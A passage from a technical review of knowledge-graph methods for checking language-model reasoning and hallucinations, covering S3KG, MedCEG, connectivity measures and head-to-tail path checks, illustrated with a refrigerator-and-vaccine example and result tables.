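Suppose the evidence contains only (refrigerator, warmed to, 14 °C) and the response contains only (refrigerator, warmed to, 8 °C). The graphs share one of their two original labels, "refrigerator", but none of the new labels from the five rounds, because each new label includes a temperature. Each graph has two original labels and ten new ones, all different, so K is 1 between the graphs and 12 for each graph with itself, and S_WL = 1/12. However, if the embeddings of "14 °C" and "8 °C" pass the 0.65 similarity threshold, which seems quite possible for two temperatures, the program treats them as the same label. S_WL then rises to 1 even though the response gives the wrong temperature.

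For S_SBERT, the program writes each triplet as a short sentence and matches every triplet in the first graph to the most similar one in the second. It then averages the embeddings on each side and takes the cosine similarity of the two averages, replacing negative values with 0. Extra triplets in the second graph do not lower this term. That suits a test of support, where the first graph comes from the response and the second from the source, because a response need not repeat everything in its source. But averaging can hide one unsupported triplet among many supported ones.

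Arumugam and colleagues tested S3KG on nine sets of paired texts, where the task was to decide whether both texts meant the same thing. S3KG had the highest F1 on five sets. On a sixth, it was beaten only by a simple measure of word overlap, whose perfect score the researchers attribute to a quirk of the data. Its largest lead was 0.892 to 0.816, on paragraphs about interactions between species. It trailed on two sets of short texts and on financial text. The researchers attribute the financial result, 0.767 against 0.848, to poor extraction.

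These results are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best α for each dataset using the same data they used to calculate the score. Half the pairs in each set were equivalent, so a program that called every pair equivalent would have an F1 of 0.667. S3KG's F1 of 0.692 on pairs of news sentences is barely higher.

It is also hard to tell how much the graph's structure contributes. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), a shorter paper by the same group (Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues), reports results for eleven values of α. According to the formula, setting α to 1 removes structure from the score entirely, yet on four of the five sets of paragraphs made by altering knowledge graphs, this setting gives an F1 within 0.006 of the best F1.

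In the researchers' own example, two sentences about a tennis final differ only in who beat whom, and S3KG correctly gives them a low score of 0.48. The longer paper attributes the low score to the direction of the arrow in the graph. But the shorter paper lists a score of 0.83 at α = 0 and 0.14 at α = 1. By the formula, this means that S_WL stayed high and S_SBERT produced the low score. Elsewhere the shorter paper treats α as the weight on structure, so the two α labels may be swapped.

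*Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026) tests more clearly what graph structure contributes. It uses FactKG, a set of 108,675 claims, each paired with DBpedia triplets about the entities it mentions. The task is to decide whether the triplets support or refute the claim.

| Method | All claims, % correct | Negated claims, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 29 graph features | 66.5 | 41.1 |
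| Graph neural networks (two versions) | 69.6 and 69.7 | 50.6 and 48.4 |
| BERT, reading the triplets as text | 92.7 | 91.7 |

The 29 features included the number of components, the number of the claim's entities that appeared in the graph, and the types of relation. BERT is a small language model that takes the claim and triplets as ordinary text. Claims were more often refuted when the graph had many components and more often supported when it had more arrows, so structure carries some information about support, though the words of the triplets carry far more. Because the graphs represented evidence rather than anyone's reasoning, the result doesn't show whether structure is more informative about the links within an argument.

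### Triplets or whole sentences

Extracting triplets takes time and introduces errors, so it is only worthwhile if checking triplets is more accurate than checking the original text. When Hu and colleagues compared methods on the same responses, checking individual sentences raised macro-F1 by about 5 points over checking whole responses, and checking triplets raised it by about 10. Checking short phrases did worse than checking sentences, partly because the phrases overlapped.

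Other comparisons are less consistent. In the table, the SummEval and QAGS-X rows show Sansford and colleagues' results with their smallest entailment model, except for the figure for sentences with their neighbours, which comes from Agrawal. The HOVER and EX-FEVER rows come from Jeon and Lee's tests, with claims that draw on several Wikipedia articles. Sawczyn and colleagues used WikiBio, a set of machine-written biographies. Its measure, AUC-PR, summarises how well a method finds hallucinations without raising false alarms.

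| Test | Measure | Without triplets | With triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (63-word summaries), whole summary | balanced accuracy | 66.0 | 71.5 |
| SummEval, each sentence with its neighbours | balanced accuracy | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| QAGS-X (18-word summaries), whole summary | balanced accuracy | 75.5 | 75.2 |
| HOVER, four articles needed, all supplied | macro-F1 | 63.2 | 66.6 |
| HOVER, four articles needed, search results only | macro-F1 | 59.7 | 55.8 |
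| EX-FEVER, three articles needed, all supplied | macro-F1 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| WikiBio, verdicts on sentences | AUC-PR | 93.6 | 92.5 |
| WikiBio, verdicts on triplets | AUC-PR | 86.2 | 93.4 |

Triplets seem to help most when a text contains several facts and the evidence is complete. An 18-word summary has few facts to separate. When a search misses one of the four articles, a rule that requires every triplet to pass will reject true claims. Jeon and Lee attribute the EX-FEVER result to the wording of its claims, which follows the source so closely that checking each claim in its original form works well.

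Much of the benefit on SummEval may come simply from using smaller pieces of text. Agrawal scored 70.0 by resolving the references in each sentence and checking it together with the sentences on either side. His sentence-level methods took about half an hour, while GraphEval+ took eight hours.

The last row of the table favours triplets by design, because the competing method scores only sentences, and the researchers had to average those scores to get a score for each triplet. Their error-correction experiment is better evidence that judging triplets instead of whole sentences is useful. When GPT-4o tried to correct the biographies without help, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. This rose to 25% when it was given a list of suspect sentences, and to 31% with a list of suspect triplets.

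### True claims that are missing from the evidence

A true claim that the evidence does not mention, such as the refrigerator's age, should get the verdict "neutral", but language-model judges often misjudge such claims. Hu and colleagues found that Claude 2 tended to label neutral triplets "contradicted" because it relied on its own knowledge, and its F1 for the neutral verdict was below 20 out of 100.

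In the FactKG experiments, Upadhyay and colleagues gave 300 claims to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini without any evidence, and the models judged 72% and 75% of them correctly. With the evidence, both reached 84%. A judge that can get so many claims right from memory can easily mark a true claim as supported even when the evidence doesn't support it. More recent models have memorized more facts, so the problem may be worse for them unless they are also better at keeping to the evidence.

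Jeon and Lee treat this knowledge as an advantage. They add a first stage in which the model judges the whole claim directly, partly so that its memory can fill gaps in the search results. This raised macro-F1 from 55.8 to 63.1 on the HOVER claims that need four articles. The added stage is useful for finding out whether a claim is true, but the verdict no longer shows whether the evidence supports it. Memory may not be the main reason for the improvement, because direct judgement without documents scored 48.9 on these claims, about the same as random guessing. The improvement may instead come from judging the whole claim, which may be more lenient than requiring every triplet to pass.

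Even if a checker always recognised neutral triplets, evaluators would still have to decide how to count them. Hu and colleagues include them in the hallucination rate, and GraphEval fails any text that contains one. This is fair for a summary, which should add nothing to its source. But the refrigerator argument relies on the general knowledge that a refrigerator warms up when it loses power, which need not appear in either document. T6, which places batch 7 in the refrigerator, is also neutral. Both methods therefore treat harmless common knowledge the same way as the unsupported assumption on which the whole argument depends.

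### Supported triplets with a conclusion that does not follow

Suppose the log also shows that at 01:00 a nurse moved batch 7 to another refrigerator, which kept its power. T1, T2, T3 and T5 are still supported. So is T6, because batch 7 was stored in the first refrigerator until 01:00. Every reason passes the test, but the conclusion does not follow, because the batch was in the other refrigerator when the first one warmed up.

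A program could catch the error by also checking the conclusion, T4, against the evidence. But the checker would have to combine the time of the move, the time of the power failure and the limit in the leaflet, so it would be working out the answer itself instead of testing the model's argument. An entailment model that processes the evidence in short pieces might never process the log and the leaflet together. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in RefChecker. They report anecdotal evidence that some hallucinations come from faulty reasoning, and say that triplets are poorly suited to checking these because they favour local context.

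Checking claims one at a time works for a summary because a summary is in effect a list of claims, and the list is supported if every claim on it is. In an argument, the conclusion must also follow from the reasons, and checking each reason separately doesn't test that.

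## Connectivity: whether evidence and conclusion are linked

Premise 3 is that the triplets link the evidence to the conclusion. Researchers who test this assume that a gap in the reasoning will appear as a break in the graph. It does in the refrigerator example. Without T6, which places batch 7 in the refrigerator, the warm refrigerator and the spoiled batch are in separate components of the graph.

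A program that finds such breaks could be useful because readers and language-model judges often fill gaps without noticing. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, describes a solution in which a model drew a conclusion from two facts without stating the rule that links those facts to the conclusion. The language-model judges accepted the step, but a formal proof checker rejected it.

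However, a missing rule doesn't always disconnect the graph. Deleting T3, the leaflet's temperature limit, from the full graph of T1 to T6 leaves the other five triplets in one component, even though the limit is needed to conclude that the batch had spoiled.

### Measures of connectivity

The simplest measure is the number of components, c. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* turns it into a score of 1/c, so a connected graph scores 1 and the original refrigerator graph scores 1/3. Another measure is the share of triplets in the largest component. A single stray remark affects this share less than it affects 1/c.

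Neither measure shows whether the evidence and the conclusion are in the same component. A program can check this by picking a node from each and looking for a path between them, ignoring arrow direction. Directed reachability is stricter because the path must follow the arrows. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* gives 1 point if a directed path leads from the starting conditions to the answer and 0 otherwise. It also calculates the share of nodes from which the answer is reachable. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) uses a similar measure called flow coherence, the share of nodes on paths from the problem to the answer.

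The table applies these measures to the refrigerator example, with "power failure" as the evidence node and "spoiled" as the conclusion node.

| Measure | T1–T4 | T1–T4 and T5 | T1–T4 and T6 | T1–T6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of triplets in the largest | 2/4 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 6/6 |
| Path, ignoring direction | no | no | yes | yes |
| Directed path | no | no | no | no |
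| Share of nodes that reach "spoiled" (counting itself) | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 |

T5 and T6 each remove one component, but only T6 connects the power failure to the spoiled batch. The number of components therefore doesn't show whether a trace fills the most important gap or a different one.

The share in the largest component can also rise without any gap closing. If the model added "The refrigerator became warm", the original graph's share would go from 2/4 to 3/5, although the new sentence only repeats the second one less precisely. *LongForge* (2026), which measures the quality of question-and-answer data about long documents, guards against a similar problem by merging sentences that only reword earlier ones before measuring the depth of an answer's reasoning.

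An extra component in the graph isn't always a fault. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) removed the steps in reasoning traces that had no path to the answer. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, this changed the accuracy of four models by at most 0.22 percentage points. On questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, the largest change was a fall of 3.34 points. Most of the unconnected steps therefore seem to have been unnecessary, at least in mathematics.

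The *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* results fit this interpretation. The paper classifies its component score as a reward for shorter reasoning, not better reasoning. When a model was trained without the score, accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 91.20% to 91.35%, but the average trace length also grew from 1,260 to 1,850. Accuracy on two sets of competition problems fell by about 1 and 1.6 points.

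The directed measures in the last two rows of the table come from research on statement graphs, in which an arrow means that one step depends on another. The model in *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* draws these arrows itself by listing the "parents" of each step. For the refrigerator example, it would probably list the second and third sentences as parents of the fourth. Every sentence would then lead to the conclusion, and the graph would have no break to show that the claim about where batch 7 was stored is missing.

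### How MedCEG builds a reference graph

All of these measures use only what the trace contains. A trace containing only T4, "Batch 7 has spoiled", would have a single component that includes all its triplets. As *LongForge* points out, a graph of what an answer says can't show what the answer omits, so an evaluator needs an outside standard. In *MedCEG*, Mu and colleagues use a reference graph for each medical case.

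The researchers start with a written explanation of the case. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, writes up to four, and they keep the first that reaches the correct answer. A correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, so they also tested the explanations. For 1,000 cases with a published source, a language model checked how much of the source's key evidence appeared in the explanation and found 82% of it. The reference graphs are built from these explanations, so they lack any evidence the explanations missed.

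Three language models then extract triplets from the explanation, and the graph includes those that at least two produced. Next, a language model picks the *conclusion node*, the node closest in meaning to the correct answer.

The third stage, *backward traversal*, is meant to remove facts that play no part in reaching the conclusion. The program starts at the conclusion node and collects every node with an arrow into it, then every node with an arrow into those, until no arrows lead further back. It keeps these nodes and the arrows between them and discards the rest.

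Finally, *transitive reduction* removes shortcuts. Suppose the graph contains these three triplets:

- (power failure, stopped, refrigerator)
- (refrigerator, contained, batch 7)
- (power failure, affected, batch 7)

The third triplet links the power failure directly to the batch, while the first two link them through an intermediate step. The program deletes the third so that the reference graph keeps that step.

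The rule depends only on whether another route exists, not on what the labels mean. Given (batch 7, was stored in, refrigerator), (refrigerator, belongs to, clinic) and (batch 7, was rejected by, clinic), it would delete the last triplet, although the other two don't imply that anyone rejected the batch.

### The three MedCEG scores

A language model extracts the triplets from a trace, and a program scores the trace by comparing them with the reference graph. Let G* and V* be the sets of triplets and nodes in the reference graph, and let G̃ and Ṽ be the corresponding sets for the trace.

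*Node coverage* measures how many of the reference entities the trace mentions:

R_node = (1/|V*|) · Σ_{u∈V*} max_{v∈Ṽ} sim(u, v),

where sim is the cosine similarity of the embeddings of two names.

*Structural correctness* is the share of reference triplets that the trace reproduces:

R_struct = (1/|G*|) · Σ_{t∈G*} 𝟙[t ∈ G̃].

*Chain completeness* takes only the reproduced triplets, ignores the direction of their arrows, and finds the largest component, C_max. The score is the number of triplets in that component divided by the number in the reference graph:

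R_chain = |C_max ∩ G*| / |G*|.

Chain completeness cannot exceed structural correctness, because every triplet in C_max is one that the trace reproduced. The two are equal when the reproduced triplets are all connected, so a difference means that the trace's correct facts are in separate fragments.

Mu and colleagues combine the scores as 0.5 R_node + 0.3 R_struct + 0.2 R_chain. They use the result as a training reward, which a later section covers.

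The next table takes T1 to T6 as the reference graph, without traversal or reduction. It also uses exact matching, so two names have a similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. (Mu and colleagues use embeddings for all three scores and count a triplet as reproduced if its parts are similar enough.)

| Triplets in the trace | Node coverage | Structural correctness | Chain completeness | Combined |
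|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1–T4 (original text) | 7/7 | 4/6 | 2/6 | 0.77 |
| T1–T4 and T5 | 7/7 | 5/6 | 3/6 | 0.85 |
| T1–T4 and T6 | 7/7 | 5/6 | 4/6 | 0.88 |
| T1–T6 | 7/7 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 1.00 |
| T1–T6, but with 4 °C in T2 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.85 |
| T2–T6 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.85 |

The original text mentions all seven entities and reproduces four of the six triplets, but its largest fragment contains only T1 and T2. Adding T6 connects that fragment to T4 and raises chain completeness from 2/6 to 4/6, whereas adding T5 raises it only to 3/6. Chain completeness therefore works as its designers intended here, because it rises most when the most important gap is filled.

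The combined score penalizes a missing link less. The original text gets 0.77 even though it never connects the warm refrigerator to the batch, mainly because node coverage makes up half the score. A trace that mentioned all seven entities and got every relation wrong would still score 0.5.

These figures also hold only if the extractor doesn't fill the gap. MedCEG's extraction prompt includes an instruction to add certain missing steps, so T6 might appear in the graph even when it is absent from the trace.

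### A connected graph with the wrong temperature

As the first section showed, changing the leaflet's limit to 20 °C does not change the shape of the graph, although the conclusion no longer follows. The same is true if the log records 4 °C instead of 14 °C and the model copies this correctly but still concludes that batch 7 has spoiled. Every figure in the first table stays the same.

Connectivity doesn't reveal the error because each temperature belongs to only one triplet, so no path between two other nodes can pass through it. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues call such nodes *dead nodes* because they can't connect other nodes in a chain of reasoning, though they can still be the end of one. Four of the seven nodes in the complete refrigerator graph are dead: the power failure, the two temperatures and "spoiled". Measurements and limits will often be dead nodes, because they usually appear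 as the object of a single triplet.

A more general version of the problem doesn't depend on numbers. If we replace T4 with (batch 7, does not have state, spoiled) and leave the other five triplets unchanged, the graph again keeps its shape, so any measure that ignores the labels must give the two arguments the same score. But the arguments have the same reasons and opposite conclusions, and consistent reasons can't entail both.

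Comparison with a reference graph helps somewhat, because it takes the labels into account. If the log really recorded 14 °C and the model wrote 4 °C, the trace would fail to reproduce T2. The table shows that this lowers the score only slightly. A complete trace with the wrong temperature scores 0.85, which is higher than the original text's 0.77. A trace that left out the power failure would also score 0.85, even though the conclusion doesn't need that detail once the log has established the temperature. This is because structural correctness counts every reference triplet equally, whether or not the argument depends on it. With embeddings, the two temperatures might even count as a match, as they might in S3KG, and the error would then barely affect the score.

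### The direction of the arrows

The table skipped backward traversal. In the refrigerator example, with "spoiled" as the conclusion node, the only arrow into it comes from "batch 7". No arrow leads into "batch 7", because it is the subject of all three of its triplets. The program therefore stops there, keeping T4 and discarding the other five triplets. Against this reference graph, a trace containing only "Batch 7 has spoiled" would get full marks on all three scores.

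Mu and colleagues describe the result of the traversal as "causally connected", but the arrows in a triplet graph point from grammatical subject to grammatical object, which may not be the direction of the argument.

Rewording T6 as (refrigerator, contained, batch 7) only partly solves the problem. The traversal then continues through "refrigerator" to "power failure" but still omits the vaccine and both temperatures. The reference graph would describe how the power failure affected the batch but leave out the comparison that determines whether the batch had spoiled.

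This small example doesn't show how often the algorithm does the same thing in MedCEG's medical cases. The extraction prompt asks for relations with a clear direction, such as "causes", but its sample output, which the researchers wrote to illustrate the format, has the same weakness. It describes a patient whose breast carcinoma is positive for HER2, a receptor on the cancer cells, and lists trastuzumab as a treatment. Trastuzumab targets HER2, so the positive result is the main reason to choose it. But the arrows run from the carcinoma to HER2 and from the carcinoma to trastuzumab, so tracing back from trastuzumab finds the carcinoma, the biopsy and the patient, and misses HER2.

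Liu and colleagues avoid this by drawing arrows to each step only from the smallest set of earlier steps that, together with the problem, is enough to derive it. Two sentences about the same refrigerator get no arrow between them unless one helps to establish the other, so tracing back from the answer collects its reasons. However, someone has to decide what each step can be derived from. Liu and colleagues leave this to a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which therefore does the hardest part of judging the argument before anyone measures the graph.

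### Hubs

Chain completeness ignores the direction of the arrows, so it would keep HER2 connected to trastuzumab. But it also counts connections that have nothing to do with the argument. In the same sample output, the patient's age and sex are in the same component as trastuzumab because they share the node "patient" with the biopsy that led to the diagnosis. Nearly every fact in a medical case is about the patient, so a graph can be connected even when the reasoning is poor.

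A *hub* is a node that connects many otherwise unrelated facts. In the refrigerator example, the clinic could easily become one. Suppose the model never wrote T5 or T6 but mentioned that the clinic owns the refrigerator, ordered the vaccine and holds batch 7. These three triplets would join the original three components into one, with a path from "power failure" through "refrigerator", "clinic" and "batch 7" to "spoiled". But the clinic might own two refrigerators, and nothing in the trace would show that the batch was in the one that failed.

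Part of the conclusion can itself become a hub. If the model wrote that the refrigerator contained milk and that the milk had spoiled, the graph would gain (refrigerator, contained, milk) and (milk, has state, spoiled). A path would then follow the arrows from "power failure" to "spoiled", but it would go through the milk and never reach batch 7. Reachability tests whether a path leads to a node, and "spoiled" is only one part of the conclusion, which is a whole triplet.

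Researchers knew about hubs well before they began turning reasoning traces into graphs. *Computational fact checking from knowledge networks* (2015) tested statements by looking for paths between their subject and object in a graph of about three million entities from Wikipedia. The researchers argued that a path through a generic entity such as "United States" gives weak support because so many entities connect to it, and that a measure of path length should account for this. *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness* (2019) examined paths in ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. One path connects "health" to "computer" through "care" and "person", because a person desires both care and a computer. A simple method for ranking paths favoured very common words even when they were unrelated in meaning.

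Generic nodes are harder to discount in the graph of a single trace. In a graph of millions of entities, a node's number of connections is a reasonable guide to how generic it is. But in the clinic version of the refrigerator example, "clinic" and "refrigerator" each belong to three triplets, although the clinic is incidental and the refrigerator is central to the argument.

A reference graph gives some protection. If the reference is T1 to T6, the three clinic triplets match nothing in it, so chain completeness stays at 2/6. The protection fails if the reference graph has the same hub. Backward traversal would remove the patient's age and sex from the sample output, but that step also loses HER2.

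### Connectivity as a test of retrieval

Connectivity works better as a test of whether a system has found the facts it needs. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues study systems that answer a question by first retrieving part of a knowledge graph. Their *reasoning readiness score* is

RRS = (pairs of entities in the question that a path connects) / (all pairs of entities in the question),

where the path must lie within the retrieved part of the graph. If the question mentions only one entity, the score is 1 if the system retrieved it and 0 if not. A second measure, *entity coverage*, is the share of the question's entities that the system retrieved. A program can calculate both before the model writes an answer, and neither requires knowing the correct one.

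To test the measures, the researchers generated 96 questions from a graph of 1,836 entities, most of the form "how are X and Y related?", and ran five retrieval methods on each, for a total of 480 cases. For each case, they checked whether the retrieved graph contained every entity in the correct answer and whether a language model answered correctly.

| Group | Cases | Needed evidence retrieved, % | Answer correct, % |
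|---|---|---|---|
| Entity coverage below 0.5 | 70 | 44.3 | 77.1 |
| Entity coverage from 0.5 to below 1 | 165 | 45.5 | 84.2 |
| Entity coverage of 1 | 245 | 98.4 | 91.4 |
| RRS of 0 | 261 | 54.8 | 82.8 |
| RRS above 0 | 219 | 93.2 | 91.8 |

Both measures tracked whether the evidence was present much more closely than whether the answer was correct, probably because the model could answer many questions from memory.

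It is less clear how much the paths themselves contributed, because entity coverage, which ignores paths, separated the cases at least as well as RRS did. The 261 cases with an RRS of 0 also include up to 120 in which no retrieval method could have found a path. These come from running five methods on 12 questions that paired a real entity with an invented one and 12 whose entities were in separate components of the graph. The researchers give no confidence intervals because each question appears five times, so the 480 cases are not independent.

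The form of the questions also favours RRS. When a question asks how X and Y are related, the answer is whatever connects them, so a system that retrieves a path between them has often retrieved the answer. If the clinic had asked how the power failure was related to batch 7, the path through the refrigerator would be a good reply. But the clinic asked whether the batch was still usable, and the path can't settle that because it is the same whether the refrigerator warmed to 14 °C or to 4 °C. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues treat a path as necessary but not sufficient, and note that RRS can't distinguish a correct path from a spurious one.

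## Prerequisites: whether each step has what it depends on

Premise 4 is that each step has its prerequisites, which can be earlier results or background knowledge. In the refrigerator example, the conclusion that batch 7 has spoiled uses the temperature from the second sentence and the limit from the third. An example of background knowledge is the fact that a refrigerator warms up without power. Researchers test for earlier results by checking how each triplet connects to the previous one, and for background knowledge by comparing the trace with a list of facts that the question requires.

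### The head-to-tail rule

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, treat the head of a triplet (its subject) as the step's prerequisite and the tail (its object) as the step's conclusion. A trace is coherent if each triplet after the first begins with the entity that ended the previous one. One of their questions asks for Justin Bieber's brother, and the path is

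(Justin Bieber, child of, Jeremy Bieber) → (Jeremy Bieber, father of, Jaxon Bieber).

The second step requires knowing who Justin's father is, and the first step supplies this.

To apply the rule, the researchers prompt a model to write its reasoning in numbered steps. A program then looks for the Freebase triplet that best matches each step. It retrieves the ten triplets whose embeddings are most similar to the step's and scores each one as

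score = (s + m_h + m_t) / 3,

where s is the cosine similarity, and m_h and m_t measure, from 0 to 1, how fully the names of the head and tail appear in the step. The program keeps the triplet with the highest score and runs three tests in order:

1. If any triplet in the path scores below 0.7, the path has a factual error.
2. If the facts pass but a head differs from the previous tail, the path is incoherent.
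3. If the path passes both tests but the final answer is wrong, it has an answer error.

Nguyen and colleagues call a path "faithful" if it passes all three tests. A faithful path in this sense matches the knowledge graph but does not necessarily reflect the model's computation.

The rule can detect a missing step. ChatGPT was asked which currency is used today in the country that once used the Brazilian cruzado. It wrote that the cruzado was Brazil's currency from 1986 to 1989, then that Brazil was the country that used it, and answered "Brazilian real". Both steps matched the same triplet, so the second head was "Brazilian cruzado" instead of "Brazil", and the path failed. The answer was right, but ChatGPT had not included a step stating that Brazil uses the real.

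The matching is less reliable. Names make up two thirds of the score, so if both names appear in full, a cosine similarity of 0.1 is enough to pass. "Batch 7 was never in the refrigerator" could therefore match (batch 7, was stored in, refrigerator). Pronouns can cause missed matches. If "It warmed to 14 °C" gets only 0.2 for the name "refrigerator", the cosine similarity has to be at least 0.9 to pass.

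A low score can also mean that the graph lacks the fact. Freebase has about 126 million triplets, but the researchers kept only the parts returned by the test questions' database queries. Even a true statement can fail if it is less specific than the stored fact. One trace contained the claim that Helen Keller died in Connecticut, but the stored triplet has Easton, a town in Connecticut, so the match scored 0.57 and counted as a factual error.

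For a finer measure, the researchers calculate an *edit distance*, the fewest steps one would have to add or remove to turn the trace's path into a reference path. If the reference path runs from the power failure through the refrigerator and batch 7 to "spoiled", a trace that omits only the middle triplet has a distance of 1. When a question has several reference paths, the researchers use the closest one.

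### Arguments that are not chains

The refrigerator argument fails the head-to-tail rule at its third triplet. T1 ends with "refrigerator" and T2 begins with it, but T2 ends with "14 °C" and T3 begins with "vaccine". This is not a reasoning error, because the leaflet's limit is a second premise that does not depend on the refrigerator's temperature.

Reordering the triplets doesn't make the argument pass the rule, even with T5 and T6 added. T2, T3 and T4 end with "14 °C", "8 °C" and "spoiled", and no triplet begins with any of these. All three would therefore have to come last, but only one can. However, the path from "power failure" through "refrigerator" and "batch 7" to "spoiled" does pass, because it leaves out both temperatures, which are the decisive facts.

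The Bieber example has a similar omission. The conclusion that Jaxon is Justin's brother depends on Jaxon being male, but the path has no triplet for that fact. If Jeremy Bieber also has a daughter, a path with the same relations leads from Justin to her, even though she is not his brother.

Questions with two conditions also don't fit a chain. *GraphWalker* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a question-answering system on paths through Freebase. One test question asks for a film about the Korean War written by Ring Lardner, Jr. One path leads from the war to *MASH*, and another from the writer to *MASH*. A trace with both facts fails the head-to-tail rule, because the second triplet begins with "Ring Lardner, Jr." instead of "MASH". A trace with only the fact that *MASH* is about the Korean War would pass, even though it leaves out the writer. Questions of this shape make up 38% of the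 14,855 in GraphWalker's main training set.

The next section covers graphs that can show two premises supporting a conclusion together.

### Recognising a valid path

Before testing what models write, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether models could recognise a valid path. They took reference paths from Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), a set of questions that require several facts from Freebase. They made three kinds of invalid path by replacing entities at random, shuffling the triplets, or taking paths from unrelated questions. They then gave each model a question, its answer and a path, and asked whether the path was valid.

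The table shows the results for prompts without worked examples. The last column is calculated from the others and gives valid and invalid paths equal weight.

| Model | Valid paths accepted, % | Altered paths rejected, % | Shuffled paths rejected, % | Off-topic paths rejected, % | Accuracy, % | Balanced accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 79.0 | 98.7 | 90.1 | 82.6 | 87.6 | 84.7 |
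| Qwen 7B | 94.9 | 94.7 | 61.4 | 48.0 | 74.8 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 62.4 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 98.4 | 88.6 | 79.9 |
| Vicuna 33B | 83.5 | 99.4 | 90.2 | 98.0 | 92.8 | 89.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 18.8 | 99.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | 78.0 | 58.2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 70.3 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 83.3 |

The researchers conclude that the models can recognize valid reasoning. This seems fair for most of the models, but the accuracy column overstates the evidence. Accuracy is averaged over one kind of valid path and three kinds of invalid path, so a model that always answered "no" would score 75%. Llama 2 nearly did this, and its balanced accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

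The models had particular trouble with shuffled paths when the researchers gave them worked examples and asked them to reason first. ChatGPT rejected only 59% of shuffled paths, compared with 96% of altered ones. But accepting a shuffled path isn't clearly a mistake. Nearly all the CWQ questions need just two triplets, so shuffling usually means swapping them. In one of the prompt's examples, the path lists Alex Chilton's death in New Orleans before the fact that he composed "Downs". The prompt labels this path invalid, but the two facts still establish where the composer of "Downs" died.

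### The gap between answers and reasoning

In the main experiment, the models wrote their own reasoning for 1,421 questions from CWQ and 1,813 from GrailQA, another set based on Freebase. Their answers scored an average of 15.76 F1 points higher than their reasoning on CWQ and 16.44 points higher on GrailQA. F1 scores fall when a model declines to answer or ignores the required format. A path passes only if its answer is also correct, so the gap comes from correct answers whose paths failed the fact or coherence test.

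These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The newest models in the experiment date from 2023. Xu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter system answers 79.6% of CWQ questions correctly, although it can search Freebase while answering.

The "Share sound" columns give the reasoning score as a percentage of the answer score, which is roughly the share of correct answers that came with a passing path.

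| Model | CWQ answers | CWQ reasoning | CWQ gap | Share sound, % | GrailQA answers | GrailQA reasoning | GrailQA gap | Share sound, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 25.2 | 11.3 | 69 | 16.4 | 2.1 | 14.2 | 13 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.5 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 60 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 | 12 |
| Qwen 14B | 40.4 | 27.4 | 13.0 | 68 | 18.8 | 2.1 | 16.7 | 11 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.5 | 15.9 | 28.6 | 36 | 18.3 | 1.0 | 17.3 | 5 |
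| Llama 2 70B | 49.8 | 34.0 | 15.8 | 68 | 22.1 | 2.9 | 19.2 | 13 |
| ChatGPT | 49.9 | 37.1 | 12.7 | 74 | 23.7 | 4.2 | 19.5 | 18 |

Nguyen and colleagues say that the gap grows with model size, and suggest that larger models may know the answer without needing to reason. The gap is larger for larger models on GrailQA, but there is no clear trend on CWQ, where ChatGPT, which the researchers assume is the largest model, has the second-smallest gap. Even on GrailQA, the gap grows mostly because larger models answer more questions correctly. ChatGPT has the highest share of correct answers with a passing path on both datasets, so the table doesn't show that larger models are more likely to reach a correct answer by bad reasoning.

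The gap is probably also overstated, because the program rejects some good paths. The researchers compared its results with two human experts' judgements of 100 ChatGPT responses from CWQ. When the program accepted reasoning as sound, the experts agreed 95.42% of the time (its precision), but it accepted only 83.88% of the reasoning they considered sound (its recall). It therefore counts about 88% as many sound paths as the experts would. Correcting for this would raise ChatGPT's reasoning score on CWQ from 37.1 to about 42 and cut its gap from 12.7 to about 8, though this is a rough estimate based on only 100 responses.

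The true gap could be smaller still. The experts were told to mark reasoning as incorrect if it used an entity or relation outside the reference paths, so they and the program could both reject a good argument that used a different path. The check also included no GrailQA responses, so it is unclear how much bad matching contributed to the very low reasoning scores there.

### Newer measurements of the gap

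In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) measured the gap without requiring a chain. They gave three small open models 866 questions, along with enough evidence to answer them, and people judged all 2,598 responses. A step was sound if the evidence and any of the earlier steps supported it. The leaflet's limit would pass this test because it comes directly from the evidence. A trace was reliable if every substantive step was sound and the trace both addressed the question and established the model's answer.

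The answers were correct in 81.4% of responses and the traces were reliable in 73.7%, so at least 200 of the 2,114 correct answers, or about 9%, had an unreliable trace. In Nguyen and colleagues' test of ChatGPT on CWQ, the corresponding figure was about 26%. The difference doesn't show how much models have improved, because they gave the model no evidence and used a stricter rule about order.

The newer results also don't support the claim that the gap grows with size. The next table compares two models from the same family on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, labelled their responses.

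| Questions | Qwen3-8B: correct, % | Reliable, % | Gap | Qwen3-32B: correct, % | Reliable, % | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 92.4 | 90.6 | 1.8 | 96.4 | 96.0 | 0.4 |
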